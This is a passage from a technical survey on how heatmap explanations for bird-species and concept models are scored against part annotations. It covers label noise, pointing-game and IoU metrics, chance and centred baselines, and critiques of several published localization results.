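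Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons why the two kinds of labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The bird's pose, an obstacle or low resolution can hide a feature typical of the species. The majority vote erases differences within a species, for example between males and females. The workers also make mistakes, such as marking belly and tail features as present in a photograph that shows only the head.

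Unsure workers are not the main problem. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers with the highest certainty, they lost about 45% of the pairs, and agreement rose to only 84%.

The two kinds of disagreement affect a localization test differently. In 64–65% of the disagreements, or about 12% of all pairs, the worker saw the concept in the photograph but the species label marks it as absent. A test based on species labels leaves these pairs out. In the other disagreements, about 6% of all pairs, the species label marks the concept as present but the worker did not see it. The test may then include a feature that the photograph does not show.

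This share is higher among the tested pairs, because the test covers only concepts labelled as present. For instance, if the species labels marked a quarter of all pairs as present, the 6% would make up about a quarter of the tested pairs. The visibility flags remove those pairs in which the whole part is hidden. They do not remove a pair in which a female's wing is in full view but lacks the wing patch of the males that dominate the photographs of her species, so the test still uses her wing point as the target for a patch she does not have.

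Huang and colleagues prepare their concept labels the way Koh and colleagues did, so this problem affects their test too. Image-level labels avoid the problem but contain more individual error, because only one worker labels each photograph's attributes, while five mark its part points.

### Asking GPT-4o what is present

Jeon and colleagues study models whose concepts come from a language model, so most of them have no human labels. For each bird photograph, they took the ten concepts that contributed most to the model's species prediction and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, which were present. They made heatmaps only for those GPT-4o identified as present. The models they compare are therefore tested on different concepts, and a model that relies more on large parts may be tested on easier ones.

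Their instructions to GPT-4o are lenient. It should "avoid being strict", accept partial matches, and count a concept as present when in doubt. For example, it should accept a mostly white tail with a little grey as "solid white", and count greyish-brown colouring as both "gray feather" and "brown feather". It must also check whether it has been lenient and revise its answer if not.

Jeon and colleagues explain that this makes the answers less random. To test this, they repeated the evaluation for a model whose concept scores are fixed, so that only GPT-4o's answers could vary. The share of the model's top concepts that GPT-4o judged present had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and the instructions push the errors towards "present". A wrong colour does not move the target, because the part point is the same whether a wing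 is grey or brown. But it can make the result hard to interpret, since the region may miss the wing only because the photograph contains little of the named colour there.

As a check, Jeon and colleagues repeated the test on all of CUB with its human concept labels and part points. The three models kept the same order, and their Inclusion scores changed by about 3 to 6 percentage points. GPT-4o's labels therefore do not seem to have caused the ranking. How much they affect the scores is unclear, because the concepts, images and part points also changed.

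### The right place for a species label

Unlike a concept such as "black wing", the label "fish crow" does not name a part. A model could recognize the species from its head, its wings or several parts together. An analyst cannot say where the heatmap should be without knowing which features separate the species from the alternatives.

Kim and colleagues address this by comparing two species that differ in few attributes. They keep the CUB attributes that only one of the two species has and assign each to one of seven body parts. For the fish crow and the Brandt cormorant, this leaves the head and the wing. In every photograph of either species, the target is the mask of these parts, made from the nearest part points. Kim and colleagues use all 191 pairs of species that differ in at most three parts, about 1% of the 19,900 possible pairs.

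For each photograph, they make one heatmap for species A and one for species B, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the absolute difference at every pixel:

$$D(p)=|\,s_A(p)-s_B(p)\,|$$

Regions that support both species equally cancel out, and the remaining regions should mark the features that distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues then pool the photographs of both species and compute the pixel average precision of $D$ against the mask, the same threshold-free measure that Choe and colleagues used for outlined objects. The final score is the mean over pairs.

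Kim and colleagues designed the benchmark to test their own method, class activation latent mapping (CALM). A CALM network estimates, for each location, the probability that the decisive cue is there and the probability of each class given a cue at that location. It multiplies the two and adds up the products over all locations to get the class probability. The heatmap consists of these products, so it is part of the prediction. They trained the network in two ways. One directly maximizes the probability of the correct class (ML). The other, expectation–maximization (EM), uses the network's current estimate of the cue's location as a training target.

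The table gives the mean average precision in percent.

| Method | One differing part | Two parts | Three parts | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 10.0 | 13.7 | 15.3 | 13.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.0 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 15.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.8 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 16.5 |
| CAM | 24.1 | 28.3 | 32.2 | 29.6 |
| CALM (ML) | 23.6 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| CALM (EM) | 30.4 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 34.3 |

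CALM trained with EM beats CAM by 4.7 points, while the other version of CALM does worse than CAM. Every method scores higher when more parts differ, but this may be because more parts make a larger mask, not because the heatmaps are better. Even a random ranking of pixels has an average precision about equal to the mask's share of the image, and Kim and colleagues don't report this random baseline.

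The comparison with CAM also involves different networks, because CALM changes the final layers and the training. On CUB, CALM's EM version classified 71.8% of the images correctly, its ML version 59.6% and the ordinary network 70.6%. A higher benchmark score could therefore mean that CALM's heatmaps describe its network better, or that its network relies more on the differing parts.

The scaling may put CAM at a disadvantage. In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, subtracting the raw heatmap for the cormorant from the raw heatmap for the crow shows how much more each position adds to the crow's score than to the cormorant's. Scaling each heatmap separately before subtracting loses this information. Suppose the head has the highest value in both heatmaps, 4 for the crow and 2 for the cormorant. The raw difference is 2, but after scaling both values are 1 and the difference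 is 0. CALM's values are probabilities and can be subtracted without scaling.

Kim and colleagues state their main assumption, which is that the two heatmaps point to the cues that correspond to each species' attributes. This requires the attribute lists to cover whatever the network uses to tell the species apart. The example of the crow and the cormorant makes that doubtful. A cormorant is a seabird with a long neck and webbed feet, and many photographs show it on or near water. If the network uses the neck or the water, an accurate heatmap will mark them and score lower for it. The lists also describe species, not individual photographs, so a photograph may not show the attribute that is supposed to distinguish the two species.

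Kondapaneni and colleagues later used outlines, which address the same problem more directly because they follow the distinguishing feature instead of everything nearest to a part point. But a network that recognizes the Bohemian waxwing by something other than its wing stripes would still get a low score, even if its heatmap were accurate.

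## Scores for a region that contains a part, and what chance gives

The analyst reduces the heatmap, region and annotation for each image to a score. Several scores are in use, and they can give different results for the same heatmap. In the worked example, the region for "black wing" at a threshold of half the maximum contains the wing point, although the heatmap peaks on the crow's head.

### Scores based on a point

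Inclusion counts how often the region contains the part point. For $N$ tested pairs of an image and a concept, with region $R_n$ and part point $p_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{Inclusion}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,p_n\in R_n\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, "barred red tail" passes if the region contains the tail point, regardless of what else the region contains.

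Huang and colleagues apply the same check to their box around the heatmap's peak and call the result the concept trustworthiness score:

$$S=\frac{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_C}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of concepts, and $s_c$ is the pass rate of concept $c$, the share of images with that concept in which the box contains the part point. The score gives rare concepts the same weight as common ones. Suppose one concept passes in 80% of 900 images and another in 20% of 100 images. Pooling all 1,000 image-concept pairs gives a pass rate of 74%, but the concept trustworthiness score is 50%, the mean of the two rates.

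The pointing game comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They wanted to measure how well a heatmap separates one object from others in the same photograph. In one of their examples, a heatmap for "elephant" also marks a zebra in the picture. If the peak $p^*$ lies on the zebra, the heatmap misses. With a target $B$ and a tolerance of $\tau$ pixels, the rule is

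$$\text{hit}\iff \min_{q\in B}\lVert p^*-q\rVert\le\tau,\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

At $\tau=0$ the peak has to lie on the target. A positive tolerance also accepts peaks just outside it, so small annotation errors matter less.

A fixed tolerance is generous for a small bird and strict for a large one. The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK), a standard score in research on locating joints and body parts, scales the tolerance with the size of the object:

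$$\mathrm{PCK}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,\lVert p^*_n-p_n\rVert\le\alpha s_n\,]$$

Often $s_n$ is the longer side of the object's bounding box and $\alpha=0.1$. For a heatmap, the predicted location is the peak. The tolerance is about 22 pixels for a bird 224 pixels long and 10 pixels for a bird 100 pixels long, so a peak 20 pixels from the wing point would be correct on the larger bird but wrong on the smaller one. The rule of Liu and colleagues has the same form but uses the spread of the workers' clicks instead of the bird's size.

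### Scores based on an area

If the annotation is a box or a mask $B$, the analyst can measure how much of the region and the target overlap. Jeon and colleagues report two such scores for part boxes, the mean IoU and the share of the box that the region covers, which they call REP:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|R\cap B|}{|R\cup B|}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{REP}=\frac{|R\cap B|}{|B|}$$

The bars denote areas in pixels. The part of the region outside the box doesn't affect REP, so enlarging the region never lowers REP, as with Inclusion. IoU falls when the region spreads beyond the box.

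A coarse grid limits the IoU for small parts. On a 7 × 7 grid enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, the smallest possible region comes from a single hot square whose neighbours are all 0. With a threshold at half the maximum, this region covers about 630 pixels, unless the square lies at the edge of the image. A beak box of 16 × 16 pixels covers 256, so its IoU cannot exceed about 0.41.

Another score, the heat share, doesn't require a threshold. It divides the heat inside the target by all the heat in the image:

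$$\mathrm{heat\ share}=\frac{\sum_{p\in B}L(p)}{\sum_{p}L(p)}$$

The names for this score vary. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a paper on methods that trace a prediction back through a network, calls it attribution localization. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) describe the same calculation as a form of the pointing game. One result labelled "pointing game" may therefore measure the location of a single pixel, and another the distribution of all the heat.

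### Scoring the example

Suppose an annotator draws a box around the crow's wing that covers rows 2–3 and columns 3–4 of the 4 × 4 grid, and another around the head that covers only the square in row 1, column 2. The head point is at the centre of that square. The table gives the scores of the "black wing" heatmap against both parts. The area scores count whole squares, and scores that need a threshold use 0.5.

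| Score | Wing as the target | Head as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Pass | Pass |
| 90 × 90 pixel box around the peak | Fail | Pass |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| PCK with a tolerance of 22 pixels | Wrong | Correct |
| IoU | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Share of the box covered (REP) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Heat share | 0.446 | 0.286 |

The region has four squares, two of which lie in the wing box. Together the region and the box cover six squares, so the IoU is 2/6. The wing box contains 3.5 + 0.25 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.25 of the 14 units of heat, or 44.6%.

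The heatmap fails the pointing game for the wing because its peak is on the head. A tolerance of 15 pixels would not change this, because the nearest corner of the wing box is about 40 pixels from the peak. The peak is 79 pixels from the wing point, far beyond the PCK tolerance.

Both parts pass the inclusion test, so the test gives no reason to prefer the wing over the head as the source of the score. The wing has a larger share of the heat, but only because its box is four times as large. The head has 4 units of heat per square, compared with about 1.6 for the wing box.

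### What a heatmap gets by chance

The chance level is the score that a heatmap carrying no information about the part would get. If a region is equally likely to fall anywhere in the image, the probability that it contains a given point is about equal to its share of the image. For Inclusion, the chance level is then the average size of the regions:

$$\mathrm{Inclusion}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|R_n|}{|I|}$$

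where $|I|$ is the area of the image. In the example it is 4/16, or 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 adds a fifth square and raises it to 31%. Since flatter heatmaps get larger regions under a rule based on the maximum, two models can have different chance levels in the same test.

For the box of Huang and colleagues, the size is fixed and the chance level follows from geometry. Assume an input of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for these networks, and a peak that is equally likely to be at any pixel. The box contains the part point if the peak is within 45 pixels of it both horizontally and vertically. For a point at least 45 pixels from every edge, this happens with a probability of

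$$\frac{90\times 90}{224\times 224}=\frac{8{,}100}{50{,}176}\approx 16\%$$

This is a calculation from the areas, not a measurement by Huang and colleagues. The probability falls to about 8% for a point in the middle of an edge and 4% for one in a corner. If a test accepts either wing, and the two wing points are more than 90 pixels apart in one direction, the probability doubles from 16% to 32%.

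The stricter point scores have much lower chance levels. A random peak lands within 15 pixels of a given point about 1.4% of the time, and within 22 pixels, the distance PCK allows for a bird 224 pixels long, about 3% of the time. A score of 20% would therefore be barely above chance for the 90 × 90 pixel box but far above it for PCK.

For the area scores, let the region cover a share $r$ of the image and the target a share $b$. If the region covers the target no more densely than the rest of the image, then

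$$\mathrm{REP}_{\text{chance}}=r,\qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}}=\frac{rb}{r+b-rb}$$

The chance level of the heat share is $b$. In the example, $r$ and $b$ are both 1/4, so the chance IoU is 1/7 and the chance heat share is 1/4. The actual IoU of 1/3 and heat share of 0.446 are both above chance.

But a random position in the image is too easy a standard, because almost any network trained on birds will respond more to the bird than to the sky, and all the parts are on the bird. Suppose the crow fills every square with heat except the one to the right of the head, which makes eight squares. A heatmap with the same value in all eight squares and 0 elsewhere shows where the crow is but not where its wing is. Its region at any positive threshold is the whole crow, which contains the wing point and every other visible part point. The region covers the entire wing box and has an IoU of 4/8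 with it, and the heat share is 1/2. The heatmap for "black wing" does no better than this uniform heatmap on Inclusion and does worse on the three area scores.

In this small example the wing box makes up half the crow. Real parts are often much smaller. For a beak that makes up 5% of the bird, the uniform heatmap would have an IoU and a heat share of only 0.05, but it would still pass Inclusion and cover the whole beak. Unlike Inclusion and REP, IoU and heat share can identify a heatmap that merely marks the bird, provided the part is small.

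### Random and centred baselines

One can also measure the chance level, rather than derive it, by scoring artificial heatmaps on the same images. *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) does this for networks that detect polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel, in colonoscopy images. It scores several kinds of heatmap, along with random heatmaps and a smooth blob always in the centre of the image, against masks of the polyps in 1,000 images kept out of training. For the IoU, it keeps the hottest 20% of the pixels.

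The table gives the results for their main network. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM multiplies each feature-map value by its own gradient instead of the map's average gradient.

| Heatmap | Peak outside the polyp | IoU | Heat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% | 0.083 | 0.154 |
| Centred blob | 51.9% | 0.253 | 0.321 |
| Grad-CAM | 76.4% | 0.126 | 0.173 |
| HiResCAM | 40.2% | 0.219 | 0.316 |

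The random heatmaps score close to the values given by the formulas above. Their heat share of 0.154 suggests that polyps fill about 15% of the average image. For a region covering 20% of the image, that gives a chance IoU of about 0.095. The measured value is somewhat lower, as expected when polyps vary in size.

Grad-CAM beats the random heatmaps on all three scores, but only narrowly on heat share, and the centred blob beats Grad-CAM on all three. The blob contains no information about the network or the image. It scores well because polyps tend to be near the centre of the picture. A paper that compared Grad-CAM only with random heatmaps could miss this and report a success.

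Grad-CAM's poor result may be partly due to the network itself. Only 19 of the 721 polyp images in its training set showed ordinary polyps, and the rest showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed. All 1,000 test images showed ordinary polyps. On the 172 test images that the network scored at least 0.90, Grad-CAM's peak missed the polyp in 50.6% of cases and the blob's peak missed it in 47.1%, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The blob still had the higher IoU, 0.283 against 0.219. HiResCAM missed in only 5.8% of these images, so heatmaps of the same network can do far better than the blob.

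Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco trained three architectures three times each and scored all nine networks on the same 172 images. Grad-CAM's miss rate ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% across the networks. The comparison with the blob covers only one trained network, so it does not show that Grad-CAM is generally worse than guessing the centre.

They add a similar control for a test that blanks out the hottest 20% of the pixels and measures how far the polyp logit falls. On the 172 images, the average fall was 0.80 for Grad-CAM's pixels and 1.91 for the same number of randomly chosen pixels. A fall in the logit is therefore weak evidence that the hot region mattered, unless it exceeds the fall from random blanking.

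Centred baselines matter for birds too, especially in Huang and colleagues' test, which crops each photograph to the bird. A box in the middle of the crop will often contain the wing or the belly but rarely the tip of the tail. The blob in the polyp study likewise missed 18.5% of the large polyps and 76.1% of the small ones. A single chance level for all concepts would hide such differences, so it makes sense to compute one for each part. A stricter baseline would place the peak at the part's average position in the training photographs.

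### Ties at the peak

The pointing game and the 90 × 90 pixel box both assume that a heatmap has one highest pixel. A heatmap that is constant over large patches can have hundreds of pixels tied for highest. Quantus, a software library for evaluating heatmaps, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the target. A patch that barely touches the target then counts as much as a single peak in the middle of it.

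*Playing the Network Backward* measures how much this matters on 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The comparison includes LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide the image into about 80 patches of similar pixels, hide different combinations of patches, and estimate each patch's effect on the prediction. It also includes LRP-γ, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives extra weight to positive contributions. The table shows pointing-game accuracy for a ResNet-50 under three rules. The last column uses heatmaps averaged over 16 × 16 pixel cells to put all the methods on the same grid.

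| Method | Typical number of tied pixels | Any tied pixel counts | One tied pixel, drawn at random | Same 16 × 16 pixel cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,014 | 96.5% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| LIME | 1,058 | 92.6% | 72.9% | 84.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 87.3% | 86.2% | 95.9% |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 95.8% |

KernelSHAP leads Grad-CAM by nine points when any tied pixel counts, but falls behind it when only one tied pixel counts. Much of KernelSHAP's apparent advantage came from the size of its patches. Grad-CAM loses only about one point under the stricter rule, because bilinear interpolation usually leaves a single highest pixel. If the software instead copied each value of the 7 × 7 grid to every pixel in its square, the peak would be a block of 32 × 32 (1,024) tied pixels, and Grad-CAM would also gain from counting any tied pixel.

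Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco take the first tied pixel, reading row by row from the top left. This gives the same answer every time, but it favours targets near the top of the image. For the uniform heatmap on the crow, the first tied pixel is on the head, so the heatmap misses the wing. Under the Quantus rule, the same heatmap hits every part of the crow.

Ties also affect regions of a fixed size, because several pixels may share the value at the cutoff. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco checked 6,000 heatmaps and found such a tie in 1,233. Their software fills the remaining places with tied pixels in a fixed scrambled order, so that each region has exactly the required size and the pixels added don't all come from one side of the image.

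### On the bird or on the part

Norrenbrock and colleagues measured the share of heat that fell on the whole bird. Their model, CHiQPM, represents each species by five of 50 learned features, which the training does not tie to named concepts. Over all CUB test images, 83.4% of its Grad-CAM heat fell inside the bird's outline, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They note that 100% is not the ideal, since the area just outside the outline helps show the bird's shape.

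Both networks saw the same photographs, so the difference suggests that CHiQPM's heatmaps lie more on the bird. The score measures localization, although Norrenbrock and colleagues take the difference as a sign of better faithfulness. It also doesn't measure whether the heat is on the right part. If all the heat for "black wing" were on the breast, the heat share would be 100% for the bird and could be 0 for the wing. In the worked example, 13 of the 14 units of heat (93%) are on the crow, but only 45% of the heat is in the wing box.

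To test whether a heatmap singles out the wing, the analyst can compare the wing with competing parts of the same bird. One possible rule is that the heatmap must be higher at the wing point than at every other visible part point:

$$\text{pass}\iff L(p_{\text{wing}})>\max_{k\neq\text{wing}}L(p_k)$$

The heatmap in the example fails because its value is 3.5 at the wing and 4 at the head. The uniform heatmap on the crow also fails, because all its values are tied. The rule needs no threshold, and multiplying the heatmap by a constant does not change the result. If ten parts are visible and each is equally likely to have the highest value, the chance level is 10%. A network that produces the same heatmap for every concept can pass only for concepts about the part where that heatmap is highest.

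The rule is too strict for parts that lie close together. The crown and the forehead may fall in the same square of a 7 × 7 grid, and interpolation then gives them similar values, so a tiny difference decides the result. Treating neighbouring parts as one group avoids this but makes the test coarser.

A milder comparison keeps Inclusion but subtracts a baseline from the same photograph. The analyst checks how often the wing point falls inside the region for "black wing", and how often it falls inside the region for a concept about another part, such as "black beak". If both regions contain it in 70% of the photographs, the 70% comes from the regions' size and position on the bird, not from anything specific to the wing concept. If the figures are 70% and 30%, the heatmaps distinguish the two concepts.

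Zhang and colleagues subtract a heatmap for "not elephant" from the one for "elephant", which cancels regions that the two share and leaves less heat on the zebra. The resulting heatmap shows what favours one output over its opposite, so its test scores are not directly comparable with those from ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps.

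## What the test found in models that predict part features

Huang and colleagues ran their box test on concept bottleneck models, each using one of eight networks pretrained on ImageNet. Five are convolutional. The other three (DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and Swin-S) are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. A concept passes on a cropped bird photograph if the 90 × 90 pixel box around the heatmap's peak contains the part point.

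### Scores close to chance

Huang and colleagues tested the standard model of Koh and colleagues and three later variants. A hard bottleneck model gives the species classifier only yes-or-no concept predictions. A label-free model takes its concepts from a language model and learns to score them using CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. A post-hoc model adds a concept layer to a trained network. The table gives the concept trustworthiness score in percent. The last two rows are for their own model, with and without three additions to its training.

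| Model | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-S | Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.6 | 21.1 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 26.2 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| Hard | 26.4 | 25.2 | 20.6 | 28.1 | 20.7 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| Label-free | 29.5 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 12.0 |
| Post-hoc | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 40.5 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
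| Own model, basic | 44.6 | 43.2 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 45.1 | 34.7 | 34.5 | 30.2 |
| Own model, full | 62.8 | 70.5 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 42.4 |

A randomly placed box would contain the part point about 16% of the time, or less if the part is near an edge. Cropping moves beaks and tails towards the edges, so the chance level for the average concept is probably somewhat under 16%. The standard model scores slightly above 16% with the convolutional networks and slightly below it with the transformers. The comparison has no centred baseline, which might score higher than a random one. The peaks of the standard model's heatmaps therefore contain at most a little information about where the part is.

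The standard model's score is an average of pass rates, so it doesn't show how many concepts failed. The score would be the same whether every concept passed on 22.6% of its images or 22.6% of the concepts always passed and the rest never did. Huang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that most of the model's concepts are untrustworthy, and Saralajew and colleagues also describe the result as most concepts failing.

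High species accuracy does not rule out a low localization score. The standard model has both its highest accuracy, 81.5%, and its lowest localization score with Swin-S. The localization score also varies greatly with the type of network. The post-hoc model scores 34–46% with the convolutional networks and only 11–16% with the transformers. The transformers may spread information about a part over many patches, or the heatmap method may work badly on them, but the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

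### A model judged by its own maps

Huang and colleagues suspected that average pooling causes the low scores, so their model omits it. The model has 2,000 prototypes, which are learned vectors that each represent a visual pattern. It compares each prototype with the features at every grid position and keeps only the highest similarity. A linear layer then turns these 2,000 maxima into concept scores. To make the heatmap for "black wing", Huang and colleagues average the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest positive weights for that concept.

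Three additions to the training aim to put these maps in the right place. The first makes the similarities between positions in the last layer match those in a shallow layer, which is closer to the pixels. In the second, flipping or rotating the photograph has to flip or rotate the feature map in the same way. The third uses groups of concepts that describe the same part. If $k_c$ is the centre of the heatmap for concept $c$, and $\mathcal{C}_1,\dots,\mathcal{C}_T$ are the groups, it adds two terms to the training loss:

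$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{grp}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{\substack{c,c'\in\mathcal{C}_i\\c\neq c'}}\lVert k_c-k_{c'}\rVert^2\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{div}}=-\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\ \sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_i,\,c'\in\mathcal{C}_j}\lVert k_c-k_{c'}\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the heatmaps for "black wing" and "striped wing" together, and the second pushes both away from the heatmap for "black beak". The training uses no part locations, but it does use information about which concepts share a part, and it acts directly on the heatmaps that the test evaluates. These two terms would be just as low if all the wing heatmaps lay on the tail and all the tail heatmaps lay on the wing, so the network has to find the wing by learning which features predict the wing concepts.

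For ResNet-34, the first addition raises the score from 43.2% to 52.4%, adding the grouping terms raises it to 64.1%, and using all three raises it to 70.5%. The full model averages 59.1% over the eight networks, and the standard model averages 18.9%.

That 40-point gap reflects changes in both the model and the type of heatmap. Huang and colleagues judged their own model by its prototype maps, but the older models by Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positive gradients unequally and ignores negative ones. They chose Grad-CAM++ because it gave the best scores among the methods they tried, which favours the older models. About 22 points of the gap lie between the standard model and the basic version of their own, and that step changes both the model and the type of map. The other 18 points come from the three additions, all measured with prototype maps, so they are much better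 evidence of an improvement. Applying Grad-CAM++ to the new model would help to explain the first 22.

The prototype heatmaps do not show exactly what determines the concept score either. Each heatmap shows ten prototypes, while the score can depend on all 2,000. The heatmap also averages whole similarity maps, although only the highest value in each map affects the score. The average can therefore peak where none of the ten maps has its maximum.

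Huang and colleagues also ran a patch-drop experiment, which does not depend on heatmaps. They divided the concepts into ten groups by part, set the pixels of the matching part to zero, and measured how often the model still predicted the concepts correctly. The basic and full versions of their model were about equally accurate on intact photographs, but the full version became much less accurate when the part was removed. This suggests that the additions made concept predictions depend more on the named parts, in line with the higher scores. The experiment did not include the standard bottleneck model, so it cannot confirm that the older models ignore the parts.

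### Better-placed regions or larger ones

Jeon and colleagues tested label-free models on annotated images of birds, other animals, cars and skin disease, where the target is the lesion. They defined each region using a threshold of half the heatmap's maximum. They compared their own model, the Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model (LCBM), with LfCBM, the label-free model that Huang and colleagues also tested, and VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to find concepts in the training photographs, but its concept layer learns only whether the detector found a concept, not where.

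On the birds, LCBM's region contains the part point in 72.4% of cases, compared with 65.3% for LfCBM and 53.8% for VLG-CBM. The IoU of LCBM and LfCBM is much closer, at 29.7% and 28.3%. A larger region could produce this pattern, because it contains more points but also takes in more of the surroundings. Jeon and colleagues do not report the size of the regions, but one can estimate it from their other scores. Let $r$ be the share of the part box that the region covers (REP). The overlap then has the area $r|B|$, and

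$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{r|B|}{|R|+|B|-r|B|}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{|R|}{|B|}=\frac{r}{\mathrm{IoU}}-1+r$$

For LCBM on the birds, this gives $0.512/0.297-1+0.512\approx 1.23$, so its region is about 1.23 times as large as the part box. The table lists this estimate alongside the published scores, including those from the second test on birds, which used CUB's human labels.

| Images | Model | Inclusion | IoU | Share of box covered | Region area ÷ box area (estimate) |
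|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | LCBM | 72.4% | 29.7% | 51.2% | 1.23 |
| | LfCBM | 65.3% | 28.3% | 37.6% | 0.70 |
| | VLG-CBM | 53.8% | 22.7% | 30.6% | 0.66 |
| Birds, human labels | LCBM | 75.8% | 35.4% | 54.0% | 1.07 |
| | LfCBM | 59.8% | 29.7% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| | VLG-CBM | 51.2% | 26.6% | 36.6% | 0.74 |
| Other animals | LCBM | 82.4% | 28.6% | 70.1% | 2.15 |
| | LfCBM | 56.9% | 26.3% | 40.8% | 0.96 |
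| | VLG-CBM | 54.8% | 23.8% | 40.5% | 1.11 |
| Cars | LCBM | 71.6% | 30.4% | 53.2% | 1.28 |
| | LfCBM | 38.3% | 18.2% | 26.8% | 0.74 |
| | VLG-CBM | 20.9% | 11.7% | 16.1% | 0.55 |
| Skin disease | LCBM | 84.6% | 36.9% | 49.9% | 0.85 |
| | LfCBM | 86.6% | 35.3% | 46.0% | 0.76 |
| | VLG-CBM | 64.8% | 22.1% | 26.5% | 0.46 |

In the first bird test, LCBM's regions are about 1.75 times as large as LfCBM's relative to the box. Dividing the share of the box covered by the ratio of region area to box area gives the share of the region inside the box, which is about 42% for LCBM and 53% for LfCBM. LCBM therefore covers more of the part, but a larger share of its region lies outside it.

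A rough calculation shows that region size could matter. If the part box takes up 5% of the photograph and the bird 30%, a region of LCBM's size placed at random on the bird would contain the part point about 21% of the time, and one of LfCBM's size about 12% of the time. That nine-point gap is larger than the seven-point gap between the models' actual Inclusion scores. Both models score far above these chance levels, so their heatmaps carry information about the parts. But LCBM's lead over LfCBM in this test may come partly or wholly from its larger regions.

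The area ratios are estimates, because applying the formula to average scores does not give the exact average ratio, especially when the boxes vary greatly in size. The concepts also differ between the models, since GPT-4o judged only 45% of LfCBM's top concepts for the birds to be present, compared with 77% of LCBM's.

The results with human labels favour LCBM more clearly. Its regions are only about 1.3 times as large as LfCBM's, about half of each model's region lies inside the box, and LCBM's lead in Inclusion grows to 16 points. The IoU in this test is harder to interpret because CUB has no part boxes, and Jeon and colleagues describe only its part points. The results for cars are also good evidence for LCBM. Its Inclusion is 33 points higher than LfCBM's, and more of its region lies inside the box (about 42% compared with 36%), although the region is larger. For the other animals, though,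 LCBM's regions are more than twice the size of the part boxes, and its IoU is only about two points higher than LfCBM's.

The label-free model passes this test about 65% of the time, but it passes Huang and colleagues' test only 28–32% of the time with the three ResNets used there. The two tests use different heatmap methods, regions, crops and selections of concepts. The percentages therefore depend on the test as well as the model, and only scores from the same test are comparable.

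### Training on the heatmap that the test scores

LCBM has the usual layout of a pooled feature map followed by linear layers, but its training includes a loss that specifies where in the image the model should detect each concept. Jeon and colleagues cut each photograph into 49 overlapping patches, one for each position in the 7 × 7 feature map, and use CLIP to find the seven concepts that best match each patch. Each concept has a prototype, which represents its typical image features. They train the prototypes with an extra species-prediction task, in which the model represents each patch as a weighted mixture of the prototypes for its seven concepts.

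For each position, the model then keeps the three prototypes most similar to the features there. This gives every concept a target map, with high values where the local features resemble the concept's prototype. The map excludes positions where that prototype is not among the three.

The loss compares this target with a map of each position's influence on the concept score. In the notation used for Grad-CAM, with $\ell_c$ as the logit of concept $c$, the influence map is

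$$V_{c,ij}=\sum_k A^k_{ij}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i'}\sum_{j'}\frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial A^k_{i'j'}}=\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}$$

This is exactly Grad-CAM's weighted sum before the ReLU. The model converts the influence map and the target map $M_c$ into distributions over the 49 positions and minimizes the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{local}}=\sum_c D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(V_c)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(M_c)\big)$$

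The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. For the birds, this loss is added to the species loss with a weight of 0.5.

LCBM therefore trains on the quantity that the test later measures, while the models it is compared with do not. A high score shows that training moved the heatmap towards where CLIP locates the concept. It is weaker evidence that the model now uses the right part than the same score would be from a model that had never trained on its heatmaps.

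The training changes how the model computes the concept logit as well as how the heatmap looks. As with CAM, the influence map gives each position's actual contribution to the concept logit, so when the heatmap moves to the wing, the feature values at the wing's position contribute more to "black wing". Those values may still describe more than the wing, since each can depend on a large area of the photograph.

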